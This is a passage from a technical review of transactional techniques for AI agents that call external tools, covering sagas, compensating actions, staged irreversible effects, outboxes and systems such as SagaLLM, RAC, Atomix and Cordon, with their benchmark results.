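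Zhang and colleagues also use a bank transfer as an example, and it fits the billing move closely. A deposit is retriable because accounts usually have no upper limit. A withdrawal is not, since the money may not be there. For compensation it is the other way round. The bank can always pay a withdrawal back, but it may be unable to take back a deposit if the customer has spent it. The five billing steps therefore look like this:

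| Step | Compensating action | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the new account | Close it | Compensatable |
| 2. Credit it with £200 | Withdraw £200 | Retriable, and compensatable only while the money is still there |
| 3. Set the old balance to zero | Pay £200 back in | Compensatable |
| 4. Email the customer | None | Retriable |
| 5. Delete the old account | None | Retriable |

The email is retriable only if the step counts as complete once the mail provider accepts the message, because retrying can't deliver an email to a dead address. The step also needs a way to prevent duplicates, such as an idempotency key.

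None of the five steps is a pivot in the strict sense. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* uses the word more loosely for the point of no return, which may be the last step the saga can undo or the first it can only retry. In the billing move, the email is the first step that nobody can undo. But once step 3 has succeeded, only retriable steps remain, so the saga should go forward from there.

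Now suppose the old service refuses step 3 because a payment dispute has frozen the account. The refusal is permanent, so the saga goes back:

| Event | Old balance | New balance | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 opens the new account | £200 | £0 | £200 |
| T2 credits it | £200 | £200 | £400 |
| The old service refuses T3 | £200 | £200 | £400 |
| C2 withdraws £200 | £200 | £0 | £200 |
| C1 closes the new account | £200 | no account | £200 |

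The customer has the right amount again, but the new service still has a record of an account opened and closed within minutes, with two £200 entries. arc42's *Saga pattern* notes that, in sagas generally, audit records remain, as does anything other people have already seen.

The 1987 guarantee covers only steps that clearly either commit or leave nothing behind. If T3 had timed out instead of being refused, the saga would have to check the old balance first, or use a compensation for T3 that is harmless if T3 never happened.

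### Other people see the unfinished work

Unlike an atomic transaction, a saga commits its intermediate states, so the customer can spend the £400 in the table while that state lasts. Suppose the customer spends £50 from the new account just before C2 runs. The new account then holds £150, which is also the correct total.

C2 can now go wrong in several ways. If it resets the new balance to its original value of zero, the customer has £200 in the old account plus £50 worth of purchases, and the company has lost £50. If it withdraws the full £200, the new balance becomes −£50 and the total is right, but many services don't allow negative balances and would refuse. It can't take the remaining £150 and collect the other £50 from the old account, because that account is frozen, which is why the saga is going back. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns against restoring the original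 state because doing so can overwrite changes others have made in the meantime. A compensation has to start from the current state and follow the rules of the business.

One remedy is a semantic lock, a mark on a record showing that a saga is still working on it. *Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas* (Richardson, 2019) describes a shop that keeps a new order in the state "pending" until the saga has approved it. If the customer tries to cancel a pending order, the shop returns an error and asks them to try again later. Otherwise the customer might cancel the order and then receive it anyway. In the billing move, the new service could show the £200 as pending and refuse to let the customer spend it until step 3 has gone through, so the money would always be there for C2.

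Unlike a database lock, a semantic lock doesn't block everyone who touches the record, and it can last as long as an agent needs to think. But it works only if every program that spends money checks the mark. An abandoned saga also leaves the mark behind, in this case as £200 that the customer can see but never use. The service must also offer such a state, and an agent calling another company's service can't add one.

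Reordering the steps requires nothing from the services. Frank, in *Transaction Design for Databases with High Performance and Availability*, recommends a "pessimistic view", which puts updates that reduce what users can do among the compensatable steps and updates that give them more among the retriable ones. A shop should therefore reduce stock figures early in an order and increase them late. For the billing agent, this means swapping steps 2 and 3, so that the £200 leaves the old account before it arrives in the new one. The customer briefly has the money in neither account, but can't spend it twice. The withdrawal is compensatable and the deposit is retriable, so both steps are now in the right place too.

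Without a saga, this swap only moved the loss from the company to the customer if the agent stopped between the two steps. A saga continues the operation after the agent stops, so the customer is short only until the saga credits the new account or pays the old one back. The swap is safe only if something other than the agent is certain to finish the job; otherwise, the company is choosing to let its customers bear the risk.

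Microsoft also lists several smaller remedies. One is to write updates so that their order doesn't matter. If the compensation for step 3 resets the balance to £200, it erases a £30 refund that has arrived since, whereas adding £200 to the balance keeps the refund. Another is to reread a value just before updating it and restart the saga if it has changed. Microsoft also suggests choosing by risk, with sagas for low-risk updates and distributed transactions for high-risk ones. That is good advice for a company's own databases, but an agent that uses outside services can rarely choose between the two.

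### When the compensation fails too

Zhang and colleagues assume that a compensating action will succeed if the system keeps trying. Real ones don't always. To see how much this matters, take the earlier example of ten steps that each succeed with probability 0.99, where about 8.6% of runs stopped after completing at least one step. Suppose every compensation succeeds with probability 0.98. A run that stops after j completed steps needs j compensations, and all of them succeed with probability 0.98^j. The share of runs that leave some residue behind is then

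Σ 0.99^j × 0.01 × (1 − 0.98^j), for j = 1 to 9,

which comes to about 0.8%. In 10,000 runs, the number left half-finished falls from about 856 to about 80. If each compensation gets a second, independent attempt, it falls to about two.

These figures depend on the failures being independent, which they often are not. If the agent's access token has expired, it can neither continue nor undo anything. An outage that stops step 7 may also stop the compensations for steps 1 to 6. A wrong account number recorded in step 2 also sends the compensation to the wrong account. If half of all failures have a cause that also blocks the compensations, the residue rises from 0.8% to about 4.7% of runs, and the saga removes less than half of the problem.

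Waiting helps against an outage, because the compensations can run once the service is back. It doesn't help with a wrong account number, and it gives the customer more time to spend the £200 in the new account. Compensating very quickly can also go wrong, because if step 2 timed out and its request is still on its way, C2 may find nothing to withdraw and report success a minute before the £200 arrives.

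Microsoft advises treating the compensation as an operation that can itself stop halfway. The system should record its progress so that it can resume, and every undo action should be idempotent because it may run more than once. If repeated attempts fail, the system should alert a person and include details of the failure. The undo actions don't have to run in exact reverse order. Some can run in parallel, and it may be best to start with the data where errors do the most harm.

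Finding another way to finish is often better than compensating. Microsoft gives the example of a customer who has booked three flights and then can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Booking another hotel is usually better than cancelling the flights, but the customer, not the system, should decide. Zhang and colleagues build such alternatives into the model itself. In one of their examples, a client withdraws $50 to pay into a friend's account, and if the deposit fails, the money goes into the client's own account at another bank. The saga counts as complete if one acceptable set of steps has committed and nothing remains of the others.

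### SagaLLM: the model plans the compensation

In a conventional saga, a developer knows the steps in advance and writes an undo action for each. An agent picks its steps as it goes, so someone or something else has to supply the undo actions. In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), the language model works out how to compensate each step, as well as which state to track, how to log it and which constraints to check. Developers used to write all of this by hand for each application.

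Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. It has two phases:

1. The model proposes itineraries, and the user comments on them until one is acceptable. Nothing is booked yet.
2. The system turns the chosen itinerary into a saga of five bookings, each with a cancellation as its compensating action. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones, the model revises the affected part of the plan, and the user approves it again.

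SagaLLM records each operation's inputs and outputs, the model's reasons for it, and a graph of the dependencies between operations. After a failure, it uses the graph to find the smallest set of operations it has to undo. For example, if the train from Berlin to Cologne becomes unavailable, it may be possible to keep the flight to Berlin. Separate validation agents also check the plans and results, because Chang and Geng consider language models unreliable at finding their own mistakes.

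They tested the system in March 2025 on four problems from REALM-Bench, a set of eleven planning and scheduling problems, some of which include disruptions. They also gave the same problems to Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 without it. In one problem, a family has to coordinate airport pickups and cooking for a Thanksgiving dinner at 6 p.m., and then a flight due at 1 p.m. is delayed until 4. Claude 3.7's revised plan broke four of the stated rules. It left the oven unattended, allowed only 30 minutes for an hour's drive, cut the time for the side dishes from two hours to 90 minutes and moved dinner to 6:30. o1 followed all the rules but added half an hour to a drive for traffic that wasn't in the problem.

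Chang and Geng attribute such errors to the growing conversation, in which the model focuses on the latest change and overlooks earlier constraints. SagaLLM therefore stores the constraints outside the conversation and uses two checking agents, one for travel and one for food, each with a context of less than 1,000 tokens. This is a reasonable solution to the problem they found, although today's models are far better at keeping track of long tasks. But the dinner tests planning, with no payment to refund or booking to cancel, so it provides little evidence that the compensating actions work.

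### Robust Agent Compensation: a log and a fixed program

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the recovery out of the model. It leaves the agent unchanged and adds a harness layer that monitors every tool call. The layer consists of three procedures.

The first is a tool interceptor. Before each call, it writes a record marked "pending" to a log on disk. It then runs the tool and either marks the record "completed" and adds the result, or marks it "failed". After a failure, it calls the failure handler and updates the agent's context with a report of what happened.

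The failure handler first checks whether the error looks temporary. If so, it repeats the call, pausing between attempts to avoid overloading the service. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool call that would serve the same purpose. If that fails too, it starts the rollback.

The rollback procedure uses the log to determine which calls depended on which, then undoes each call before the ones it depended on. To undo a call, it looks up the compensating tool and runs it with inputs taken from the original call and its result. If a compensation fails, the procedure stops and reports the error to the user.

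In the billing move, the log would show steps 1 and 2 as completed and step 3 as failed. The rollback would withdraw the £200, using the account number from step 1, and close the account, so the agent would not have to work out the recovery itself. The agent would then read in its context that the move had failed and that the £200 was back where it started.

RAC can get the tool that undoes a given action from the developer's settings or from the description of the tool that performed it. Perera and colleagues propose adding a field for this to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for describing tools to agents. Whoever writes a flight-booking tool could then name its cancellation tool once for every agent that uses it. If neither the settings nor the description names an undo tool, RAC queries a language model.

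Perera and colleagues criticise SagaLLM on three counts. It has to make a new plan whenever something unexpected happens, which can turn into an expensive loop. It relies on a language model to write the code, choose the compensating actions and fill in their inputs, and the model can get any of these wrong. It also can't protect an agent that runs ordinary code written in advance. The second criticism applies to RAC too in most of the tests, because it used a language model to find the compensations and their inputs unless Perera and colleagues stated otherwise. RAC's record of what happened and the procedure that works through it are fixed.

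### How the two compared

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two simpler agents built in LangGraph, a common agent framework. One was a plain agent that reasons before each action, and the other had extra instructions and examples on how to recover from failures. All of them used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same tools, including those for undoing actions.

The first test bed was τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. An agent succeeds if it completes the request, or if it declines and hands the customer to a human without leaving side effects. The results over three rounds were as follows:

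| | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Shop | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Phone company | 45% | not given | 100% | 99% |

Although the two systems nearly tied at the phone company, RAC completed 99% of the requests there, while SagaLLM completed 2% and handed nearly all the rest to a human. Both outcomes are safe states, but a company that bought an agent to serve its customers would prefer completed requests. RAC also used 176,000 tokens per task to SagaLLM's 100,000 and took nearly twice as long, which is unsurprising because it completed far more requests.

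REALM-Bench supplies only descriptions of the problems, so Perera and colleagues had to write the tools themselves. They ran five problems three times each. Nearly every system, including the plain agent, solved nearly every problem, so the systems differed mainly in the tokens and time they used. On the Thanksgiving dinner problem without the late flight, SagaLLM used 238,000 tokens and took almost ten minutes, while RAC used 9,000 tokens and took 15 seconds. RAC's success rate on that problem is unclear, because one table in the paper lists three successes in three runs and another lists one.

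These problems describe their possible disruptions in advance, so a planner can prepare for them. Perera and colleagues therefore added three with surprises. In the first, machines in a factory break down temporarily, and in the second they break down for good. In the third, an agent books flights for three people, the last booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. They also repeated these runs with GPT-5.4. The table shows the number of successes in three runs:

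| Problem | Model | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Temporary breakdown | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third flight fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Third flight fails | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

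When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits on tokens and planning rounds for the permanent breakdown, it made ten new plans, performed about 34,000 needless compensations and used 5 million tokens before giving up. This replanning loop, which they warn about, is the paper's strongest evidence for keeping recovery out of the planner. Undoing and redoing work thousands of times would be dangerous with real bookings, even if the saga ended in a clean state, because each cancellation may incur a fee.

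The comparison has weaknesses. Perera and colleagues couldn't run the published SagaLLM code and got no reply from its developers, so they repaired it themselves, and the SagaLLM results are for their repaired version. They also designed the three problems on which RAC does best, and three runs are very few. The flight problem is the purest test of compensation, and no system solved it with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucinations, but if a fixed program does the undoing, the stronger model should not have made RAC worse. The model may have chosen the wrong compensations or inputs, which RAC leaves to it when nobody has defined them. They did not test GPT-5.4 with compensations written by a developer, which would have shown whether that was the cause.

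The evidence supports logging every call and letting a program work through the log, since this added little overhead and usually did at least as well as the alternatives. It doesn't show that a model can reliably find the right undo action.

### Tools that have no undo

RAC assumes that a tool without a known compensating action has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which can't be undone. If RAC raised an error every time an agent printed something, it would disrupt normal work. They add that no compensation system can help when a tool has side effects that can't be undone.

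Before making a call that can't be undone, a system can delay it or ask for permission. After the call has run, the system can still leave the earlier steps in place. Suppose the billing agent has sent the email and the old service then permanently refuses to delete the old account. RAC finds no compensation for the email and skips it. It puts £200 back in the old account, withdraws £200 from the new account and closes the new account. The log shows a successful rollback and both balances are right, but the customer has an email about an account that no longer exists. RAC's design doesn't include a point of no return, so it undoes the earlier steps when it should have left them in place and asked a person to deal with the old account.

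The rule also fails if RAC doesn't find an undo that exists. If the language model overlooks the withdrawal tool, RAC treats the £200 credit as harmless and leaves it in place. It can then report a complete rollback while the customer still has £400, or close an account with money in it.

Other designs check whether an action can be undone before it runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classifies actions as fully, partly or not compensable when the rules are written, before any agent runs. An action without a compensation then needs explicit authorisation. *POLAR* (2026) works out the full sequence of recovery actions before a call goes ahead, using a formal description of how the objects that the tools change relate to each other. Whoever approves the call can inspect this sequence or see that none exists. When a system only records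 its steps and reverses them later, people discover which steps can't be reversed after the damage is done. Planarian takes snapshots of an agent's local state and records compensating actions for remote changes, and Wang and colleagues note that its rollback works only if those actions exist and succeed.

The print command is a weak reason for RAC's default. A developer can mark the few harmless tools once, and the system can treat every other tool without an undo as irreversible. If the developer forgets to mark a harmless tool, the result is an unnecessary question, which is less harmful than the unnoticed wrong balance that a forgotten undo causes under RAC's rule.

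### Rollbacks in Cloudflare Workflows

Sagas are also available as a commercial service. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a product called Workflows for programs with many steps, which saves the result of each step so that the program can continue after a crash. Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau, in *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, explain how developers can now attach an undo function to each step. For step 2 of the billing move, it might look like this:

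```js
await step.do(
  "credit-new-account",
  () => newBilling.credit(customer, 200, "move-17-credit"),
  { rollback: () => newBilling.reverse(customer, "move-17-credit") }
);
```

Here "move-17-credit" identifies the payment, and the `reverse` call cancels that payment if it exists and otherwise does nothing. The rollback then follows these rules:

- It starts only when the whole workflow is about to fail. If the developer's code catches an error and carries on, nothing happens yet.
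- The undo functions run one at a time, in the reverse of the order in which the steps started. When steps run in parallel, they may finish in a different order, but the starting order is on record.
- The step that failed gets its undo function called as well, because it may have changed something before failing. A payment company may have taken the money without the workflow ever receiving the payment's number. The undo function must therefore cope with having no result to work from.
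- Each undo function can have its own time limit and number of retries.

If the service crashes during a rollback, it reruns the workflow's code from the beginning but reads the results of completed steps from storage instead of repeating them. This restores the undo functions without crediting the customer again.

This fills the gap in the 1987 guarantee, which assumed that a failed step leaves nothing behind. But if an undo function still fails after all its retries, Workflows skips the remaining ones and marks the workflow as failed. That is sensible if C2 can't withdraw the £200, because C1 would otherwise close an account that still has money in it. It makes less sense for a flight and a hotel, where a problem with cancelling one is no reason to keep the other. In the same article, Kavitha and colleagues show the code developers used to write by hand, which includes a comment that the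 undo must continue if one part fails. Developers who need that behaviour in Workflows have to catch the error inside the undo function and raise an alarm themselves.

Kavitha and colleagues also describe no way to mark a point of no return. Their main example moves money between two banks and then emails a confirmation to both account owners. A comment in the code suggests reversing both payments if the email step fails. But if the email was sent and only the email service's reply was lost, the rollback would cancel a transfer that both owners have been told went through. The transfer is complete before the email step, and that step is retriable. The developer should catch the error and keep retrying the email, or move it to a separate workflow, so that an email failure can't trigger the rollback.

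Workflows is made for steps that a developer has written in advance. An agent can still use it if the agent's harness offers the complete billing move as a single tool, which Workflows then carries out even if the agent crashes. When nobody can foresee a task's steps, a log like RAC's is the closest substitute, provided someone has already listed an undo action for each tool.

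## Holding back irreversible steps until the rest is settled

A saga can take back the £200 but not the email. The only sure way to avoid sending a wrong email is to wait until the rest of the move is certain, and the same goes for deleting the old account. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a side effect irreversible if the software that runs the agent can't restore the previous state by itself. By that definition, a deletion at another company is irreversible even if that company keeps backups, because only its staff can use them.

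A staged effect is a side effect that the harness records but holds back until commit. In the billing move, staging works like this:

1. The agent opens the new account, credits it and sets the old balance to zero. The harness carries out these calls immediately.
2. The agent calls the email tool. The harness stores the address and the text, sends nothing, and replies that the message is queued.
3. The agent asks for the old account to be deleted. The harness stores this request too and gives the same reply.
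4. The agent reports that it has finished. The harness checks the accounts, records the commit, and only then sends the email and the deletion request.

If the check finds that the £200 went to another customer with a similar name, the harness discards both queued calls and a saga undoes the first three steps. This is possible because staging delays the irreversible steps until the commit. Without staging, the agent would already have emailed the customer and deleted the account.

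However, a "queued" reply contains no result. If the old service issues a closing statement when it deletes an account, the agent can't attach that statement to an email it writes before the commit. Staging therefore suits steps at the end of an operation, whose results no other step needs. The agent also has to understand that "queued" does not mean "sent", or it may tell its user that the customer has already been notified.

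The harness could also stage steps 2 and 3, but it would still have to release them one after the other. This would only shorten the time during which the customer has £400, or nothing.

Such protection is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep their memory between tasks, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### The outbox and Try-Confirm-Cancel

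Ordinary programs had this problem long before agents did. For example, a shop has to store an order in its database and send a message about it to the warehouse. If it sends the message before the database commits, the commit may still fail. If it waits until afterwards, it may crash before sending the message. Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox* (2025) describes the usual solution. The shop writes the message into a database table, the outbox, in the same transaction as the order. A separate program, called a relay, then sends the messages in the table.

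A harness can do this with its own database. Once it has confirmed the first three billing steps, it runs:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE moves SET status = 'committed' WHERE id = 17;
INSERT INTO outbox (id, action) VALUES
  ('move-17-email', 'email the customer'),
  ('move-17-delete', 'delete the old account');
COMMIT;
```

Either the move counts as committed and both calls are in the outbox, or neither is true. The agent can now crash without consequences, because the relay doesn't need the agent.

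If the relay itself crashes after sending the email but before recording that it did, it will send the email again when it restarts. Richardson therefore requires the receiver to recognise duplicates, for example by remembering the identifiers of messages it has processed. Repeating the deletion is harmless, but preventing a duplicate email requires a provider that accepts an idempotency key. Without one, the billing customer might get two identical emails, which would be better than getting none. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) notes that an outbox and duplicate detection together still don't guarantee that effects at different services happen exactly once.

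An outbox has another weakness, which is that nobody has asked the old service whether it will accept the deletion. It may refuse an hour after the harness queued the call. Try-Confirm-Cancel avoids this by making the service itself hold the change. Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, show how it works for a traveller who needs connecting flights from two airlines:

1. **Try.** The client books a seat with each airline. Each airline reserves the seat and returns a link with an expiry time.
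2. **Confirm.** If both bookings succeed, the client gives the two links to a coordinator, which confirms them and repeats any request that gets no answer.
3. **Cancel.** If one flight is full, the client cancels the other reservation. If the client crashes instead, the reservations expire without anyone's help.

The airline has kept the seat free, so a confirmation that arrives in time should succeed. If it arrives late, the traveller can be left with half a journey, just as an expired hold could leave the billing customer with £400. The coordinator then returns a log of what happened to each booking, and a person has to sort it out. Pardon and Pautasso suggest that the coordinator give up early when a deadline is too close.

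Reservations work for seats and stock, which a service can set aside. An email provider has nothing comparable to reserve, and most services that could offer tentative changes don't, so the harness usually has to hold back irreversible steps itself.

### How Atomix decides when to release

Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues built, extends the outbox to any tool an agent calls. Each tool gets an adapter, a short piece of code that names the resources a call touches, supplies an idempotency key and assigns the call to a class. The class determines what happens to the call:

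| Class | Examples | When the agent makes the call | At commit | At abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database writes, refundable bookings | Atomix runs it and returns the real result | Atomix accepts it as final | Atomix runs the compensating action |
| Bufferable | Local file writes | Atomix stores it and replies "staged" | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Emails, transfers, physical actions | Atomix stores it and replies "queued" | Atomix runs it | Atomix discards it |

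A transaction then goes through these stages:

1. **Open.** While the agent works, the adapters record everything it reads and every effect it causes or requests.
2. **Seal.** When no call is still running, the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, closes the list. If another effect turns up after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. **Progress check.** Every transaction has a place in a common order. For each resource, Atomix keeps a marker, the frontier, which shows how far along that order all work on the resource has finished. The transaction waits until no earlier work on any of its resources is outstanding. Atomix then checks whether anything the agent read has changed, and if so it aborts the transaction and tries again.
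4. **Commit or abort.** At commit, Atomix releases the held calls. At abort, it discards them and compensates the reversible effects in reverse order of dependency, as RAC does.

Suppose another agent is already paying a £30 refund into the old billing account when the move begins. The move has to wait for the refund, then fails the check because the £200 balance the agent read is out of date. Atomix undoes the first three steps and drops the email and the deletion, and the agent starts again with £230. Without this check, the harness could have deleted an account with £30 in it.

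Reversible effects remain visible while the transaction is open. As in a saga, the customer still has £400 between steps 2 and 3 and can spend it.

### What the Atomix tests found

Mohammadi and colleagues tested three things and wrote all the competing methods themselves in one harness. These included a saga, Try-Confirm-Cancel, and checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and repeats the calls.

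In the recovery test, GPT-4.1 attempted 30 tasks from the retail part of τ-bench, and each tool call failed with a fixed probability. Some faults occurred before the call ran, others occurred after it had taken effect, and some calls arrived twice. A task counted as clean only if the agent completed it without leaving residue or duplicates. At a fault rate of 30%, a task with ten calls has a 97% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so the test is much harsher than normal operation.

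An experiment on irreversible effects used a workflow that ends by sending a message to a real mail and webhook receiver. The experiment forced the workflow to abort 100 times for each of five reasons, such as a timeout, an outdated read or a failed tool. None of those 500 messages should have gone out. In 500 further trials the message was valid, and every method delivered it every time.

The last test combined the difficulties. Four agents worked on two orders, some trying to cancel an order while others changed it, and faults struck between the change and an irreversible confirmation. A clean run had no contradictory changes, no outdated writes, no wrong confirmations and no duplicates. These were the results:

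| Method | Clean shop tasks, 30% faults | Wrong messages sent, of 500 | Clean combined runs, 10% faults | Clean combined runs, 30% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 84% | 65% |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 3% | 0 | 79% | 63% |
| Check for outdated reads, then retry | 7% | not tested | 82% | 62% |
| One lock for the whole workflow | not tested | not tested | 81% | 62% |
| Locks, log and rollback | 3% | 0 | 70% | 24% |
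| Saga | 7% | 400 | 68% | 24% |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 | 63% | 25% |
| No protection | 0% | 500 | 67% | 17% |

The recovery result is weaker than it looks. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay completed 16, effectively a tie. When faults came in bursts of three, at about 12% of calls overall, Atomix reached 67% and an unprotected agent reached 60%. On ten web tasks with GPT-5 at a 30% fault rate, Atomix reached 57%. Locks with a log and rollback reached 48% on those tasks but only 3% in the shop. Such large differences between test beds suggest that the details of each set-up matter as much as the method.

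The message test is more convincing because its result is easy to explain. A saga sends the message before it detects the failure, and checkpoint replay sends it again when it repeats the calls. Any method that holds the message until commit avoids both problems. Try-Confirm-Cancel did as well as Atomix once Mohammadi and colleagues had written the extra code for the email tool, about 50 lines compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. The evidence therefore supports holding messages back, whichever system does it.

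In the combined test, the first four methods in the table are statistically tied, but the other three have drawbacks compared with Atomix. Try-Confirm-Cancel needs more code for each tool, checking for outdated reads throws away finished work, and the single lock makes agents wait 96 milliseconds on average. That wait is short because the test used a scripted pause instead of a model. With GPT-4o-mini doing the planning, agents waited 1.65 seconds per run under the single lock and 0.64 seconds under Atomix. Try-Confirm-Cancel had slightly more clean runs than Atomix (28 of 30 against 27).

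A message that is held back may never be sent. In a small test of the prototype, Mohammadi and colleagues killed the process before a pending effect had run, and the effect was lost in all 100 trials. Nothing was sent twice, but a lock-in must also ensure that committed actions are completed. *Beyond Memory* (2026) therefore recommends committing external actions as recorded intentions and delivering them through an outbox, so that a relay can pick them up later.

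### Checking what the whole task amounts to

Atomix checks whether a transaction is complete and up to date, but not whether it follows the rules of the task. When Mohammadi and colleagues submitted 22 transactions that broke those rules, Atomix committed all 22. After they added a program that checks the rules just before commit, Atomix rejected all 22. For the billing move, such a program would confirm that the new account belongs to the right customer and holds the full £200.

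*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) centres on this check. It starts from tasks in which every step looks acceptable but the whole does not. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them and posts the summary to a company chat channel. Reading logs and informing colleagues are both normal, but together they may publish the key.

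Cordon runs file changes on a private copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each new result draws on, so the chat message remains linked to the log files even if the summary no longer contains the exact key. Before commit, it examines all of this together and blocks the task if, for instance, data derived from a secret would reach a destination without permission, or a clean-up command would delete an unusually large number of files. Cordon can count the deletions before they affect the real files because they have happened only on the copy.

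Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect every time. Defences modelled on existing products, such as output filters and rules for single tools, stopped 14 cases in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon has rules for all five kinds of risk in these workflows, so the result shows that the rules work on foreseen dangers but doesn't measure how often Cordon would fail on dangers that no rule covers.

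The checks did little harm to ordinary work. On samples from two standard benchmarks, agents scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% either way on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. In the risky workflows, a policy of approving every flagged action raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. Token use fell by about a quarter, mainly because Cordon cut some runs short, so a similar saving is unlikely on harmless tasks.

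Cordon's private copy also made rollback cleaner. In 15 trials with failed file operations, it restored the previous state in about 4 milliseconds, and the work could continue every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking.

*Agentic Transaction* applies the check more often, to each round of a data analysis. Its agent explores the data, runs code and validates the outcome. If validation fails, the harness discards the round's files and removes the attempt from the agent's context, and the agent retries up to twice.

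One of the signals for a retry is a measure of whether the agent's code rests on evidence. A small local model calculates how probable it finds a piece of code, using

confidence = exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The harness calculates it once with the findings from the exploration in the model's context and once without them. If the findings make little difference, the agent probably wrote the code without using them, and the harness asks for another attempt.

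On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6% with Qwen3.5, against 64.0% for Claude Code running the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the scores were closer (77.4% against 74.2%), at five times the cost. In the most relevant comparison, which covers one subject area, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts were left in the files and the context, so discarding them evidently protects later rounds. But nothing in these tasks was irreversible, so the results don't show how well the validation would prevent a mistaken email or deletion.

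A check also has to run just before the commit. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that the state an agent saw while planning may have changed by then, but that not every change matters. In their example, an agent is about to publish a data snapshot that has passed its tests. A routine audit note and a newly failed test both give the snapshot a new version number, so checking version numbers would stop the agent in either case. For the billing move, it is better to check just before the deletion that the old balance is still zero than to check whether anything in the account has changed.

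### When one release succeeds and the next fails

The billing move ends with two irreversible calls to different companies' services, and the harness can't release them at the same instant. If the email goes out and the old service then rejects the deletion, the operation is only partly committed. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no harness can prevent this unless the services themselves offer a prepare step or tentative changes.

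The order of release can make partial commits much rarer. Suppose that, after all retries, the email fails in 0.1% of moves and the deletion in 2%. If the harness sends the email first, about 2% of moves end with the email sent and the account still there (0.999 × 0.02). If it deletes the account first, only about 0.1% end with the account deleted and no email sent (0.98 × 0.001). The call most likely to fail should go first because, if the first release fails, nothing irreversible has happened and the harness can still roll everything back. Atomix releases held calls in the order the agent made them, so the agent would have to request the deletion before the email.

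For the cases that remain, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out and what failed. It also labels every abort to distinguish a clean rollback from one that left something behind. Mohammadi and colleagues tested the labels by making 30% of compensations fail. Atomix labelled all 600 transactions correctly. With the labelling switched off, it reported 36 transactions as clean although they had left something behind.

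A record is useful only if somebody acts on it. For the billing move, it should state that the customer has received the email, that the £200 is in the new account, and that the old service refused the deletion, with the reason. A clerk can then resolve the deletion with the old service and leave the rest of the move in place.

Sometimes the harness doesn't know whether a released call went through. After a crash, Cordon resends such a call only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it. If someone later discovers that the agent read the wrong customer number, they can use the links to find the emails and deletions that resulted.

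### Who decides what is irreversible

This protection depends on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 wrong messages, because a call labelled reversible never enters the queue. In 200 trials, adapters that named too few of the resources a call touches led to 66 broken invariants. Naming too many caused no errors and only made agents wait for each other more often.

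Many tools already carry labels of a kind. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's developer add hints that say whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy something and whether it reaches the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared these hints with their own labels for 536 tools on 20 servers. They use five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
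| No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact previous state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate the effect | 115 |

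Waghmare and Sufi found comparable hints for 481 of the tools. When they translated the hints into the five classes, 118 differed from their labels; 85 were stricter and 33 more lenient. The dangerous errors are 14 of the lenient ones. Of the 98 comparable tools that they label irreversible, the hints mark ten as having no effect and four as restorable, so a harness that relied on the hints would run these 14 without holding them back. The hints also cannot express that an action can be compensated, so all 13 comparable tools in that class were misclassified.

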